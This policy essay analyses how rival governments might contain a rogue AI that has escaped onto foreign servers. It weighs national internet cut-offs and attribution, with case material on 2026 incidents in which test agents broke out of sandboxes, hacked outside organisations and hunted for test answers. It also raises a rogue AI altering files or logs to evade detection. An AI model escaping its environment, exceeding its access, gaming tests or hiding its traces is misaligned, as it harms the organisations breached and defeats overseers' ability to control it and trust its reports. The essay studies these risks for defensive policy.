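A month earlier, the White House had accused Chinese actors of copying the abilities of American models on an industrial scale, though it did not accuse Beijing of endorsing this. American officials could therefore easily take a Chinese request for technical details of an American model as another attempt to copy it, even if the request was meant to help catch a rogue AI. Still, this distrust did not prevent the September agreement on an incident channel.

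### If the receiver does the work itself

Much of the danger in a request comes from letting the sender's people or software into the receiver's systems, and from the information the receiver sends back. Washington could ask for less of both by describing the model, listing the addresses where it had last seen copies, and explaining the flaw they were using. Chinese engineers would then write their own scanner and patch, and check each address before shutting anything down. Beijing could order the shutdowns so that its defenders could always monitor at least part of the network, and could report only that the work was done.

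This deals with most of the abuses, since there would be no foreign program to spy, no foreign patch to hide code and no list of infected machines to help an attacker. If it cut *D* from 40 to 10, the threshold with *B* at 30 would fall from 0.57 to 0.25. The work would probably be slower and less thorough than a joint effort, but even if that reduced *B* to 20, the threshold would be only 0.33. Washington might also support its story with evidence that would be too damaging for a deceiver to give, but Beijing can reduce its risk without waiting for it.

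The method doesn't stop a government from using a claim of lost control as an excuse. But Beijing may not need to know whether the claim is true before it acts. Its engineers can check whether a model is running on Chinese servers without permission, and Beijing would want it removed whether it was a rogue AI or an American weapon. Suspicion would matter afterwards, because a government that feared a cover-up would have one more reason to keep a copy of the model as evidence.

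The method would also leave Washington unable to confirm the result. File fingerprints would only partly help Chinese engineers, because even a slight change to a file gives it a new fingerprint, so a rogue AI able to alter its own files could escape the search. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors might one day examine a data centre and report only whether it complied with an agreement. They call the idea speculative. Such an inspector would still be software running inside a rival's data centre, so both governments would have to trust whoever built it.

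## The view that each state would cut itself off instead

A government that trusts neither a rival's request nor a rival's software can still protect itself by cutting its own networks off from the rest of the internet. It can do this without anyone's agreement and before deciding who is behind the emergency. Beijing or Moscow could order a cut-off while still doubting Washington's account, so a cut-off could easily come before any joint action.

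A cut-off would also do part of what Washington had asked. If Moscow cut Russia off, the AI's copies on Russian servers would lose most of their routes out, and Americans would be safer even without an agreement. If all three governments cut their countries off within a few hours, the result would resemble joint disconnection without the shared evidence. But the three countries differ greatly in how well they could isolate themselves.

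### Russia

Russia has openly prepared to cut itself off. Its "sovereign internet" law has two parts, according to The Moscow Times (2019). The first allows for a Russian alternative to the domain name system, so that web names would still work if the country disconnected itself in an emergency. Russia has a reason to want its own system, since nine of the 12 organisations that run the existing system's top-level servers have their headquarters in the US, according to *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025). The second part requires internet providers to buy and install equipment that can filter traffic by its content as well as its destination. If there is a threat, the regulator, Roskomnadzor, can manage the whole country's network centrally, according to another report in The Moscow Times (2019).

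Officials justified the law as a defence against human attackers, particularly Americans. The Moscow Times (2019) reported that Russia presented the law as a response to the "aggressive nature" of US cybersecurity strategy. Leonid Levin, a Russian lawmaker, said it was meant to keep the internet working during events such as a massive hacker attack. A rogue AI breaking in from abroad might look much like a human attack to the people running the network.

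The first tests went badly. One source told Reuters that communication quality fell considerably when operators began installing the equipment in the Siberian city of Tyumen in September 2019. Providers in the Urals switched it on for short periods that November. Five reported slowdowns, poor signals or temporary outages, and at least one could not block Telegram, a messaging app that a court had banned in 2018, according to The Moscow Times (2020). Epifanova (2020), in *Deciphering Russia's "Sovereign Internet Law"*, expected full implementation to be extremely difficult.

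One obstacle is that Russia has more than 5,000 separate networks. The Internet Society's *Russia's 'Sovereign Internet' Law* explains that several of them get their addresses directly from the European registry, which lets them more easily switch the companies that carry their traffic. The law reduces this independence by requiring every operator to give Roskomnadzor diagrams of its network.

A later test came closer to a real cut-off. Over one weekend, the authorities tried to disconnect several regions from the global internet, including Chechnya, Dagestan and Ingushetia. The disruption in Dagestan lasted nearly 24 hours, according to The Record's *Russia disrupts internet access in multiple regions to test ‘sovereign internet’*. However, cutting off a few regions is much easier than closing every route out of the country.

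Russia has far more practice at shutting down mobile internet. *Russia Recorded Nearly 12,000 Internet Shutdowns Since May 2025, Report Says* (Kohanets) cites a monitoring project that counted 11,903 shutdowns between May and 29 December 2025, affecting 75 regions on 20 August alone. The usual explanation was the threat of Ukrainian drones. But *State control over the internet and digital platforms*, an overview by the EU's asylum agency (EUAA), cites an investigation that found no drone attacks in 26 of the regions that lost service in May and June. Russian authorities are evidently willing to cut people off as a precaution or on a pretext, which makes an early cut-off in an AI emergency more plausible.

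Governments are also willing to accept economic losses to restrict their own internet access. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, cites a count of 37,166 hours of shutdowns and other restrictions in Russia in 2025, more than three times the total for Pakistan, which ranked second. mts.kg's *Digital Suicide at $20 Billion* gives a rough estimate of $11.9 billion for the damage to Russia's economy, which appears to include the cost of blocking social media and slowing traffic as well as complete shutdowns.

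To limit the damage, the Russian government keeps a "white list" of services that go on working on phones during a shutdown. Russian censors used to block particular sites and leave the rest open, but dekoder's *Whitelist (Internetzensur)* (2026) explains that since about 2024 they have increasingly restricted access by default and let through only what they have approved. A white list would shut out a rogue AI's copies even at addresses the government doesn't know about, which a list of blocked addresses can't do.

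Russia's whitelist of sites and apps included government services, the Mir payment system, several large banks and apps that monitor blood sugar, according to Громова's guide for Russian users, *«Белый список» сайтов и приложений в России*. By November 2026 it had more than 900 services. Maksut Shadaev, the minister responsible, said it could not grow without limit because operators face technical constraints (Коммерсантъ, *Шадаев заявил о близости предела для расширения «белого списка»*, 2026).

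In August 2026 the ministry told hosting companies to move the approved sites into separate blocks of addresses, a plan that the security service, the FSB, had already endorsed. The Moscow Times' *Интернет-операторам велели создать для россиян отдельную сеть из сайтов «белого списка»* (2026) reports that the purpose is to block banned sites and tools for getting around censorship. The change would also help against a rogue AI, because a copy of the AI on a rented server could get through the filter if it shared a block of addresses with approved sites.

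A mobile shutdown, however, disconnects phones but not data centres, so it would do nothing about the copies on rented Russian servers in the three-country case. To isolate those servers, Moscow would need its border controls, which it has tested much less.

### China

China starts with more central control than Russia. The Internet Society notes that Russian networks have had more freedom than Chinese ones to choose their own connections. China also has the Great Firewall, a system of many devices that filter traffic between China and the rest of the world. Henan province also has its own filter, which blocked 4.2 million web domains in total between November 2023 and March 2025. Beijing may therefore already have some of the equipment it would need to isolate a single province.

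An incident on 20 August 2025 gives some idea of what China's national firewall can do. *Analysis of the GFW's Unconditional Port 443 Block on August 20, 2025* (Wu, 2025) reports tests run from inside and outside China during the incident. Every internet connection has a port number that tells the receiving computer what kind of service it is for, and port 443 is the usual one for encrypted web traffic. When a computer in China tried to reach a foreign server on that port, the firewall sent back forged messages that made the server appear to have refused the connection, so the computer gave up. Connections from abroad to Chinese websites failed in a similar way.

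The block lasted about 74 minutes, from 00:34 to 01:48 Beijing time. It cut off most foreign websites and disrupted services that depend on servers abroad, including Apple's and Tesla's, according to TechRadar's *China cut itself off from the global internet for an hour*. Nobody outside the Chinese government knows whether it was deliberate. The forged messages did not match any known firewall device, and Wu suggests they came from a new device or from an old one in an unusual or faulty state. Even if the block was a mistake, the equipment could block the main kind of web traffic across the border.

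But the block would have been a poor defence against a rogue AI. Other common ports stayed open, including port 22, which administrators use to log in to distant servers and copy files to them. A copy of the AI running in China could have sent its files abroad that night through one of these ports. To stop it, the authorities would have had to block every port, which would have disrupted much more than websites.

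### The United States

The US has more than 2,500 internet providers, but about a dozen handle most of the traffic (West 2021, *Building Cyber Walls*). Vermeer thinks the government might be able to isolate the country if it could make all the American companies that run the internet's main long-distance networks withdraw their routes at the same time. It would first need the legal power to order this.

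The U.S. law usually cited as allowing a cutoff is section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934. It lets the president close radio stations after proclaiming a national emergency, and close facilities for wire communication after proclaiming "a state or threat of war involving the United States." Brookings takes the first power to cover mobile phone networks and the second to cover the internet. On that reading, the president could shut down mobile phone networks more easily than the cables that data centres depend on.

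Lawyers disagree about whether the second power reaches the internet. Next TV's *Rosenworcel Warns of Potential Presidential Ability to Shut Down the Internet* reports that a 2010 Senate report concluded that section 706 lets the president take over communications facilities. Jessica Rosenworcel, a member of the federal communications regulator, pointed out that nobody had directly applied it to the internet. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) describes the section as rarely if ever invoked. West, a military lawyer at US Cyber Command writing in a personal capacity, argues that the internet mostly falls outside it and that the president has no clear power to force a shutdown.

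West also expects that most cyberattacks would not amount to a state or threat of war. A rogue AI fits that condition even less well because it isn't a country. To use the clearest legal language for closing cables, the president would have to proclaim a threat of war while the United States was trying to convince China and Russia that no country was attacking another.

Without such a power, officials depend on courts and on companies' goodwill. In the DNSChanger case of 2012, the US government took over servers that criminals were using to spread malicious software, and then needed internet providers to cut off infected computers voluntarily, which took many months. In all four of RAND's crisis exercises, Smith and colleagues report, the players questioned whether the US could carry out a wide shutdown of the machines under attack, and they thought the country had no plan for one. The government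 may not know what a shutdown would cost. A summary by Rep. Eshoo's office of a 2020 bill, the *Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act*, includes a requirement for an official estimate.

So Washington, the government most likely to know first that an American model had escaped, would be the least able to isolate itself quickly.

### How much time a cut-off would buy

Vermeer stresses that shutting down the internet would contain a rogue AI without eradicating it. If Beijing cut China off, a copy already on a Chinese server could still spread through every network in China. Chinese engineers would have to find it with less outside help, and the Americans who knew the model best could no longer easily send them new indicators of compromise or learn from the engineers' findings. A government could reduce this problem by keeping a few lines open for emergency teams, much as Russia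 keeps its approved services running.

A cut-off does more about the copies that are still outside. How much time it gains depends on how complete it is and how fast the AI is spreading. Suppose the number of copies abroad doubles every *T* hours and each copy keeps trying to get in. If a cut-off lets through only a fraction *f* of the attempts, the copies abroad must become 1/*f* times as numerous before the country faces the same danger as before. That takes

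delay = *T* × log₂(1/*f*)

Iran gives a realistic value for *f*. On 28 February 2026, during American and Israeli military operations, its connectivity fell to about 4 percent of normal by one measure, according to *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (2026). With *f* at 0.04, the number of copies must grow 25-fold, which takes about 4.6 doublings. The cut-off therefore gains about 14 hours if the copies double every three hours, and more than four and a half days if they double once a day. By another measure, Iranian traffic fell below 0.1 percent of its earlier peak, but even that would gain only about 30 hours if the copies doubled every three hours.

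So a cut-off helps least against the fastest AI, which is the one governments would most want to stop. The formula is also optimistic, because it assumes that attempts get through at random, whereas a capable AI would look for whatever remained open, such as a satellite link or an unblocked port. Still, a day could be enough to repair the flaw the copies were using, and a patched country would be much safer after it reconnected.

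Before cutting itself off, a government would have to weigh the damage to its own economy. Lists of approved services can keep domestic payments working, but they don't replace a foreign cloud provider that a hospital or factory relies on. China's 74-minute disruption came in the middle of the night, and Iran's January shutdown lasted about ten days. The damage and the pressure to reconnect both grow each day. When a government reconnects, it has to judge whether other states have removed their copies of the AI, so the cut-off only postpones the question of whether to trust them.

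### What the neighbours would think

A state that suddenly isolates itself may also look as if it is preparing an attack, since an attacker would want to protect its own networks from retaliation. Vermeer raises a similar worry about a far more extreme measure, in which the US would explode nuclear weapons in space to disable the computers a rogue AI was using with electromagnetic pulses. Other nuclear powers would take this for a pre-emptive strike unless Washington had convincingly communicated its intentions. A cut-off should cause less alarm because it doesn't directly harm anyone else's equipment.

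How much a cut-off should alarm a rival depends on how unusual it is for that state. Suppose a rival believes there is a 1 percent chance that a state will attack this week, and that a state planning an attack would cut itself off first half the time. If a state with no such plan would cut itself off only one week in a thousand, a cut-off should raise the rival's estimate to about 83 percent. If the state often cuts itself off for other reasons, say one week in ten, the estimate should rise only to about 5 percent. These numbers are illustrative, but an American cut-off would probably be more frightening than another Russian one. Russia's thousands of shutdowns so far have been regional and mostly on phones, though, so closing its whole border would also be new.

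Outsiders might also misjudge whether a state was cut off. During Iran's January shutdown, the country's routes to the rest of the internet appeared largely restored while its people still had no service, because the authorities were blocking traffic by other means. A rival watching only the routes could have concluded that Iran was back online.

If everyone already knew that a rogue AI was spreading, a cut-off would be an obvious precaution and would reveal little about a state's plans. It would alarm rivals most if a government acted before they had heard of the AI. A public explanation would help, although a government preparing an attack could give the same one.

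## Whether a rogue AI can be told from a state attack in time

A government can cut off its own networks without knowing who is attacking them. To ask a rival for help, it has to say what the threat is, and the rival will want evidence. Before 2026 there was little real evidence of how long it takes to identify an attacker. That year, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google broke into other organisations' computers without their developers intending it. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped the tests once they knew, so these incidents were milder than an emergency in which a rogue AI resists being stopped. But somebody still had to work out whose software had got in and whether a person had sent it.

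### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*), and Hugging Face ended it two days after noticing it (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*). When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it had established that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole intrusion, but it did not know which model the system used or whose it was. It also could not tell whether someone had bypassed the safeguards on a commercial model or had used one that anybody can download.

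OpenAI did not know either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July its monitoring software raised an alert about unusual activity in its research systems, but at first nothing linked this to Hugging Face. The next day OpenAI found Hugging Face access credentials among files that its agents had stored with an outside service, and it contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials because the intruder had taken them. It had also found the same outside account, and the name of an OpenAI server, in its own investigation. The two companies had been investigating the same incident, and OpenAI said so publicly on 21 July.

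Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 actions during the attack, most of which failed. About 700 agents took part, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). Greenblatt investigated the incident with two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

Hugging Face used AI to read the record of those actions in hours, when it would normally have taken days. It first tried commercial models that run on their makers' servers, but these refused the material because it was full of real attack commands and their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Tom's Hardware identifies them as Anthropic's Fable 5 and an earlier Opus model. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model from the Beijing company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines so that none of the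 data left the company.

An American company therefore relied on a Chinese model to investigate an attack by American models. In a crisis between governments, American officials might hesitate to use a Chinese model to determine whether China was the attacker, and could lose time if American models refused to help. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose a capable model in advance and have it ready on their own machines. But faster analysis would not have settled who was responsible. Hugging Face knew in some detail what the intruder had done and still could not identify it.

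### Incidents the victims had not reported

Hugging Face at least knew that something had broken in, but the Australian government apparently learned of a similar breach only because OpenAI reported it. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government released in November, to reconstruct what followed.

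OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past test and training runs, and its security team had written it up by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later, and on 15 September they confirmed that the portal had a weakness. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent.

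OpenAI had passed up better opportunities to tell the Australian government about the breach. Chief executive Sam Altman met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September, and another executive met senior officials on 14 September. Neither appears to have mentioned the breach (Hashim, 2026, *Hacking is the least worrying part of OpenAI's Australia incident*). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public on 23 September.

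*OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that OpenAI apologised on 29 September. The company said it had delayed telling the government because it needed time to investigate and wanted to give a full account, but it now thinks it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. In an emergency, Washington would also have to choose between warning Beijing early and waiting until it was certain, with more to lose. If it warned early, it might have to correct its story, and a suspicious government could take the correction for a lie, but if it waited, Beijing would ask what it had been doing in the meantime.

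On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's public statement, Anthropic began to review its past test runs, and by the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 runs. It contacted the organisations on 27 July and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. The earliest incident dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by publication had not noticed anything.

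Even this search missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found in August while preparing records for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no others as serious. Hashim reports that Google's models broke into other companies in May. Google discovered this in July but disclosed nothing until *The Wall Street Journal* reported it in September.

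Outsiders can sometimes find this kind of activity without the developer's help. Hashim reports that in September Transluce, an AI safety organisation, published evidence of other OpenAI agents trying to hack into websites, in some cases perhaps as early as 6 March. But that evidence came out more than six months after the activity may have begun.

### Why most of the evidence sits with the developer

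The same AI model could carry out the same break-in as a rogue AI or on the orders of an intelligence agency. The victim sees the break-in but not whether anyone ordered it. The victim can look for clues in what the intruder was after and in the machines and accounts it used.

Thomas Wolf, one of Hugging Face's founders, noticed that the intruder there was browsing cybersecurity datasets and ignoring things a human attacker could sell. Another employee, Adrien Carreira, pointed out that it had only simulated its destructive commands. Both observations make an ordinary criminal less likely, but they do much less to rule out a spy, who might also want security research and would also avoid doing damage. The intruder turned out to be a group of AI agents looking for the answers to a test OpenAI had set them, which someone who did not know about the test could hardly have guessed.

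The technical evidence suggested several possible culprits. OpenAI (2026) found that its agents had used four accounts belonging to other people, on four outside services, during the incident. Tracing those accounts would have led investigators to people who had nothing to do with the attack. Hugging Face also thought the intruder's software was based on a security research tool, but many people use such tools. The name of an OpenAI server was a better lead, but an attacker could have planted it to frame OpenAI.

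The developer's log is much stronger evidence than the victim's records, which cannot show whether anyone told the agents to attack Hugging Face, however complete they are. Because the agents ran on OpenAI's own systems, the company had a record of the task each agent received, the commands it issued and the reasoning it wrote down as it worked. An investigator with this log can check whether anyone gave them that instruction.

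The log has weaknesses, though, and some of them matter most in a dispute between states:

- A log can show that nobody gave the order through the recorded channel. It can't show that nobody gave one elsewhere, or that nobody deliberately left the test environment easy to escape.

- People can misread a log. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by its models, partly because the models had written that they thought they were in a simulation. After a closer look it decided that their reasoning had been biased towards that conclusion, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what they said they believed.

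- The log covers only what happens on the developer's machines. In the three-country case it would record the escape, but once copies were running on rented servers in China and Russia, the evidence of what they did next would be there.

How much a log proves also depends on who reads it. Suppose, for illustration, that investigators start with even odds between a rogue AI and a state operation, and then find a log with no order to attack. If a state operation would leave such a clean log only one time in 20, the odds become 20 to 1 in favour of a rogue AI, or about 95 percent. That might be a reasonable estimate for the company's own staff, but Beijing would have to allow for the possibility that Washington had edited the log. If Beijing thought a deceiver could produce a convincing clean log half the time, the odds would rise only to 2 to 1, or about 67 percent.

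Independent inspection would narrow the gap, and the Hugging Face case gives an idea of how much. Greenblatt and the two METR staff members spent six days in total at OpenAI's premises, according to METR's full report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, so they could see why agents had joined the attack. But OpenAI defined the period in question as 7 to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from that week. The investigators did not see OpenAI's own report before it came out, and their remit did not include checking its claims or assessing the extent of the damage.

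The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has since asked for much more access, so that outside experts can run the models involved and analyse their training data. An American developer would probably find it far harder to give that access to Chinese or Russian investigators, who would arrive with less goodwill than METR did.

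The Decoder also reports METR's count of 44 incidents in which AI agents built by leading companies faked their results, escaped from tests or did things their users had not wanted. These incidents should make a government somewhat more willing to believe that an unknown agent in its networks got there by accident. They are weaker support for a claim that no one could have intended a particular intrusion, since most were presumably nothing like an attack on a foreign state.

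### What American players did while the culprit was unknown

RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises, about the Los Angeles cyberattack, tested how officials might behave before they know who is responsible for an attack. Smith and colleagues ran four two-hour sessions, each with different players and a facilitator who played the national security adviser. In the first of two rounds, the players heard that similar attacks were happening around the world and had to recommend a response without knowing the source.

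The four groups had 50 players, of whom 17 were current or former officials and 33 were analysts. The last group was all officials, while nine of the 12 people in the third were junior analysts. The exercises therefore give a fair idea of which questions come up, but they are weak evidence of what a real cabinet would decide.

In all four sessions the players argued about who had probably done it, and whether China was involved. They also feared further attacks, and this uncertainty pushed them towards more aggressive and preventive steps, even disruptive ones. They worried that China or other states might take advantage of the crisis, and wanted ways to deter them while the United States was busy.

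The players used the term "no-regret" for steps that made sense whoever the culprit was. Besides isolating data centres, these included strengthening cyberdefences around critical infrastructure and military command and communications. These steps commit Washington to nothing, but Beijing would see the United States protecting its military communications and preparing to deter China. If Washington then asked to work together, Beijing would have some reason to think the request was a cover.

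The players wanted the government to be able to work out quickly where an AI agent came from, who owned it, and whether an attack was an accident. Some also wanted to capture copies of the model and study them. The players doubted that the government could do this alone, because most people with the skills work for AI companies and much of the information belongs to the owners of the affected networks. They suggested setting up a back channel to China before any crisis.

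In the scenario, the government took about a week to learn whether a rogue AI or a state was behind the attack. The designers chose that interval to move the story along, but it is not absurd when a whole government is investigating a deadly attack.

### Whether the answer would come in time

In the 2026 incidents, recognising an AI's part usually took longer. OpenAI recognised its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack 11 days after it began. It took up to 54 days to do so for the Australian breach, and Anthropic took about seven months for the January breach. The victim of the Australian breach then waited another four weeks.

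If an AI copied itself and the number of copies doubled only once a day, there would be about 2,000 times as many after 11 days. A cut-off as severe as Iran's in February 2026 would hold back an AI spreading at that rate for about four and a half days, less than half of the 11 days.

These delays probably overstate how long identification would take in a real emergency. The breaches in Australia and at Anthropic's three victims went unnoticed mainly because nobody was looking, but a rogue AI damaging networks in several countries would get attention at once. Every large developer would be asked within hours whether one of its models was missing. OpenAI needed only about a day to make the connection once it started investigating its alert on 19 July. It has also improved its monitoring, and says its current systems would have caught the Australian activity and alerted staff for urgent review.

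There are also reasons to expect worse. The known 2026 incidents are the ones that someone eventually found, and any still undetected have lasted longer. A rogue AI might delete or alter the logs. Most importantly, the parties in these cases were friendly. Hugging Face and OpenAI were both American companies, OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer, and Australia is an American ally. Neither victim had much reason to think that OpenAI had attacked it for a government, and OpenAI told both about its part without having been accused.

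The decisive step on 20 July also depended on each company telling the other something sensitive. OpenAI described the credentials its agents had collected, and Hugging Face confirmed which ones it had lost. In the three-country case, rival governments would hold the two halves of the evidence. Washington could describe what left the American company, and Beijing and Moscow would know what arrived on servers in their countries. Each would have to reveal its half, or trust the other's account, before anyone could check whether they matched.

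Suppose Hugging Face had been a Chinese company. On 16 July it would have announced that an unknown AI system had broken into its servers, and Beijing might have asked Washington whether the system was American. American officials would have asked the leading developers, and OpenAI, which did not yet know its model was responsible, could honestly have said it knew of nothing. Washington would have passed on the denial. Four days later it would have had to retract that denial and explain that the attacker was an American model, that nobody had ordered the attack, and that the proof was in an American company's files. This explanation would have been true, but Beijing would expect the same explanation from a government that had been caught carrying out an attack.

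## Planted evidence and disputed accusations between great powers

A government that refused to believe the American explanation could cite precedents. State hackers have planted clues pointing to other countries, and Washington and Beijing have rejected each other's hacking accusations for years. Investigators have often reached sound conclusions about who was responsible, but the accused governments have hardly ever accepted them in public.

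### A forged clue at the Winter Olympics

A false flag is an operation that plants evidence so that someone else takes the blame. On 9 February 2018, a destructive program that researchers called Olympic Destroyer disrupted thousands of computers supporting the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Its code for erasing files closely resembled code from the Lazarus group, hackers whom the US government links to North Korea. North Korea was an obvious suspect because Washington had blamed it for the WannaCry worm less than two months earlier.

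A stronger clue was the program's Rich header, a block of data that Microsoft's programming tools add to a file to record which versions of the tools produced it. According to Securelist, the research blog of the Russian security company Kaspersky, the header in Olympic Destroyer's file-erasing component exactly matched one in an older Lazarus file, which suggested that the same programmers had made both.

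Kaspersky's analysts then checked whether the header fitted the program it came with. According to the header, the programmers had used Visual Studio 6, which Microsoft released in 1998. But the program referred to a Windows component that didn't exist in 1998 and began with start-up code that only the 2010 version produces. Building almost the same code with the 2010 version gives a completely different header. The attackers had copied the header from the Lazarus file.

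The analysts also found a later copy of the program, which someone in France uploaded to a malware-scanning service on the day of the attack. Its time stamp was less than two hours after the attackers hit hotels in Pyeongchang. The attackers had removed a 60-minute delay before the program shut a computer down, and this copy had what appears to be its real header. Kaspersky thinks they were in a hurry and forgot to fake the header. Axios' *Olympic Destroyer malware a false flag operation* (2018) mentions a simpler clue from the same investigation. Lazarus protected its malware with passwords of more than 30 characters, but Olympic Destroyer's password was "123."

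Kaspersky had noticed the matching header four days after the attack but held back because the match seemed too good to be true. It published proof of the forgery in early March, about a month after the attack, even though it had the files and access to an affected hotel server. Axios warned that if the US had blamed North Korea in the meantime, it could have led to sanctions or war.

Proving that the clue was fake didn't reveal who had faked it. In February 2018, *The Washington Post* had already reported that US intelligence officials blamed Russian military spies, who they thought had tried to make the attack look like North Korea's work. More than two years later, in October 2020, a US grand jury indicted six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over a long series of cyberattacks. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020),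 two of them had developed parts of Olympic Destroyer. *The Moscow Times* reported that John Demers, the department's senior national security official, said the attackers had tried to frame North Korea and had struck after Russian athletes were barred from competing under their own flag because of doping. Russia denied involvement. The officers have not stood trial, so no court has tested the evidence.

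Anyone who has the two files can repeat the Rich header test, so a Russian company's finding could be useful to people who didn't trust Russia. Evidence of this kind would be scarcer in the three-country case. The Olympic attackers had to imitate another group's work, and they got details wrong. A government that disguised an attack as an escape would have much less to imitate. The model, the company and the test could all be real, and the government would only have to hide its order to attack.

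### Stolen tools

Genuine evidence can also mislead. In late 2017 and early 2018 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned about two hacking tools, Neuron and Nautilus, used by Turla, a group widely reported to be Russian. In October 2019 the NCSC and the US National Security Agency (NSA) announced that the tools were very likely Iranian. Turla had taken them from Iranian hackers, who almost certainly didn't know, according to NSA (2019). NCSC's *UK and US intelligence exposes Turla group attack* describes how Turla then used Iranian tools and servers to attack dozens of countries.

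Investigators told the two groups apart by comparing many victims. On some machines, an address associated with Iranian hackers had installed a tool and Turla's servers had connected to it later. On others, Turla had broken in with its own software, Snake, and then added Neuron. The tools accepted only commands encrypted with the right keys, so Turla must have obtained the keys as well.

The strongest evidence was a log file on a machine that Turla had broken into. It recorded Turla checking more than 3,500 internet addresses for another Iranian tool and marking the results "MAY BE SHELL" (a shell here is a hidden program that accepts commands). Iranian hackers would not have needed to search, because they would have had a record of where they had put their own tools. Turla had also broken into the Iranians' servers and copied lists of victims, login details and code.

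The NSA's account suggests that Turla mainly wanted the access, so it may not have been trying to frame Iran. Even so, an investigator with only one victim's records could easily have blamed Iran. Two governments needed nearly two years and evidence from many networks to work out what had happened, and the NSA warned that proving who wrote a tool is especially hard while responding to a break-in.

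A state could treat an escaped AI model in the same way. If a Chinese or Russian agency found a copy on a rented server, it could take over the copy and use it to attack targets the agency chose. Investigators would be dealing with an American model that really had escaped but was now following a government's orders, and they could not work out who was directing it just by proving where it came from.

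### The CIA's Marble code

Chinese officials can also point to an American example. On 31 March 2017, WikiLeaks released the source code of Marble, a CIA tool that scrambles the text inside hacking programs so that investigators can't link the programs to one developer. SecurityWeek reported that the code came with test examples in Chinese, Russian, Korean, Arabic and Farsi.

WikiLeaks suggested that the CIA could use Marble to make it look as if a program's author had tried to hide Chinese text, so that investigators who uncovered the text would be more convinced that the author was Chinese. Specialists quoted in CyberScoop's *WikiLeaks is probably exaggerating what’s in its latest CIA leak* disagreed. Jake Williams, founder of the security company Rendition InfoSec, thought Marble was for ordinary concealment. He thought even a quick look at the foreign text ruled out a false flag, because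 much of it was gibberish that might get past antivirus software but would not convince a person who knew the language. Another researcher, Jonathan Nichols, pointed out that Marble scrambles text in a pattern that investigators can detect and reverse. He thought an agency planning a serious false flag would do better to hire programmers who spoke the language.

China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center (CVERC) took WikiLeaks' interpretation further in *Volt Typhoon III* (2024). It noted that Marble offers more than 100 ways of scrambling text, and called the insertion of foreign languages an obvious attempt to frame China, Russia, North Korea, Iran and Arab countries.

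The code proves that the CIA could put Chinese text into its malware, but not that it ever did so to frame China. The specialists' objections make such framing less likely. Some doubt remains because Williams also thought the leak might help researchers find CIA tools that they had blamed on others, and even a tool meant only to hide its author can lead investigators to the wrong country.

There is a similar disagreement about a leak earlier that month, which revealed that the CIA had been collecting other hackers' code. The Intercept (2017) concluded that the agency was reusing the code to save time, not to frame Russia. But it warned that familiar software is inconclusive evidence of who carried out an attack, since hackers have deliberately left other groups' tools behind.

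### How often a disguise holds up

In the Olympic and Turla cases, well-resourced investigators saw through the misleading evidence. Nobody can say how typical these cases are, because a successful false flag is recorded as somebody else's attack. Ten exposed false flags, for example, could mean about one undetected success if investigators normally catch nine in ten, or about ten if they catch only half.

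Most forgeries will probably still fail eventually, because one mismatch is enough to expose them. Suppose a forger has to fake 20 details and has a 95 percent chance of getting each one right, independently of the others. The chance of getting them all right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. An investigator who checked every detail would catch the forgery almost two times in three, but one who had time to check only three would catch it about one time in seven.

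The numbers are illustrative, but planted evidence is most dangerous when people have to decide quickly, as they would with a rogue AI. A third country could take advantage of this. To stop Washington and Beijing from working together, Moscow might plant a few American military files beside a copy of the model on a Chinese server. Chinese investigators would probably discover the deception within a month, but by then the time for joint action might have passed.

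### Volt Typhoon

Washington and Beijing have argued for longer about Volt Typhoon, Microsoft's name for a group of hackers. On 24 May 2023 Microsoft and the cybersecurity agencies of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had broken into the networks of critical American services. The hackers mostly avoided malware and used tools already on their victims' machines, which left investigators few traces.

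American officials made a much more serious charge the following February, in CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024). They had confirmed break-ins at communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and the hackers had been inside some networks for at least five years. The officials had high confidence that the hackers were preparing to disrupt physical equipment if a crisis or war broke out.

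They based this judgement on how the hackers behaved. Spies usually take documents, but after breaking in, these hackers did little except explore the network and steal passwords, often more than once. The hackers probably copied one victim's password database from three servers over four years. In one confirmed case, they had reached a control system, a computer that operates machinery, and could have reached a second.

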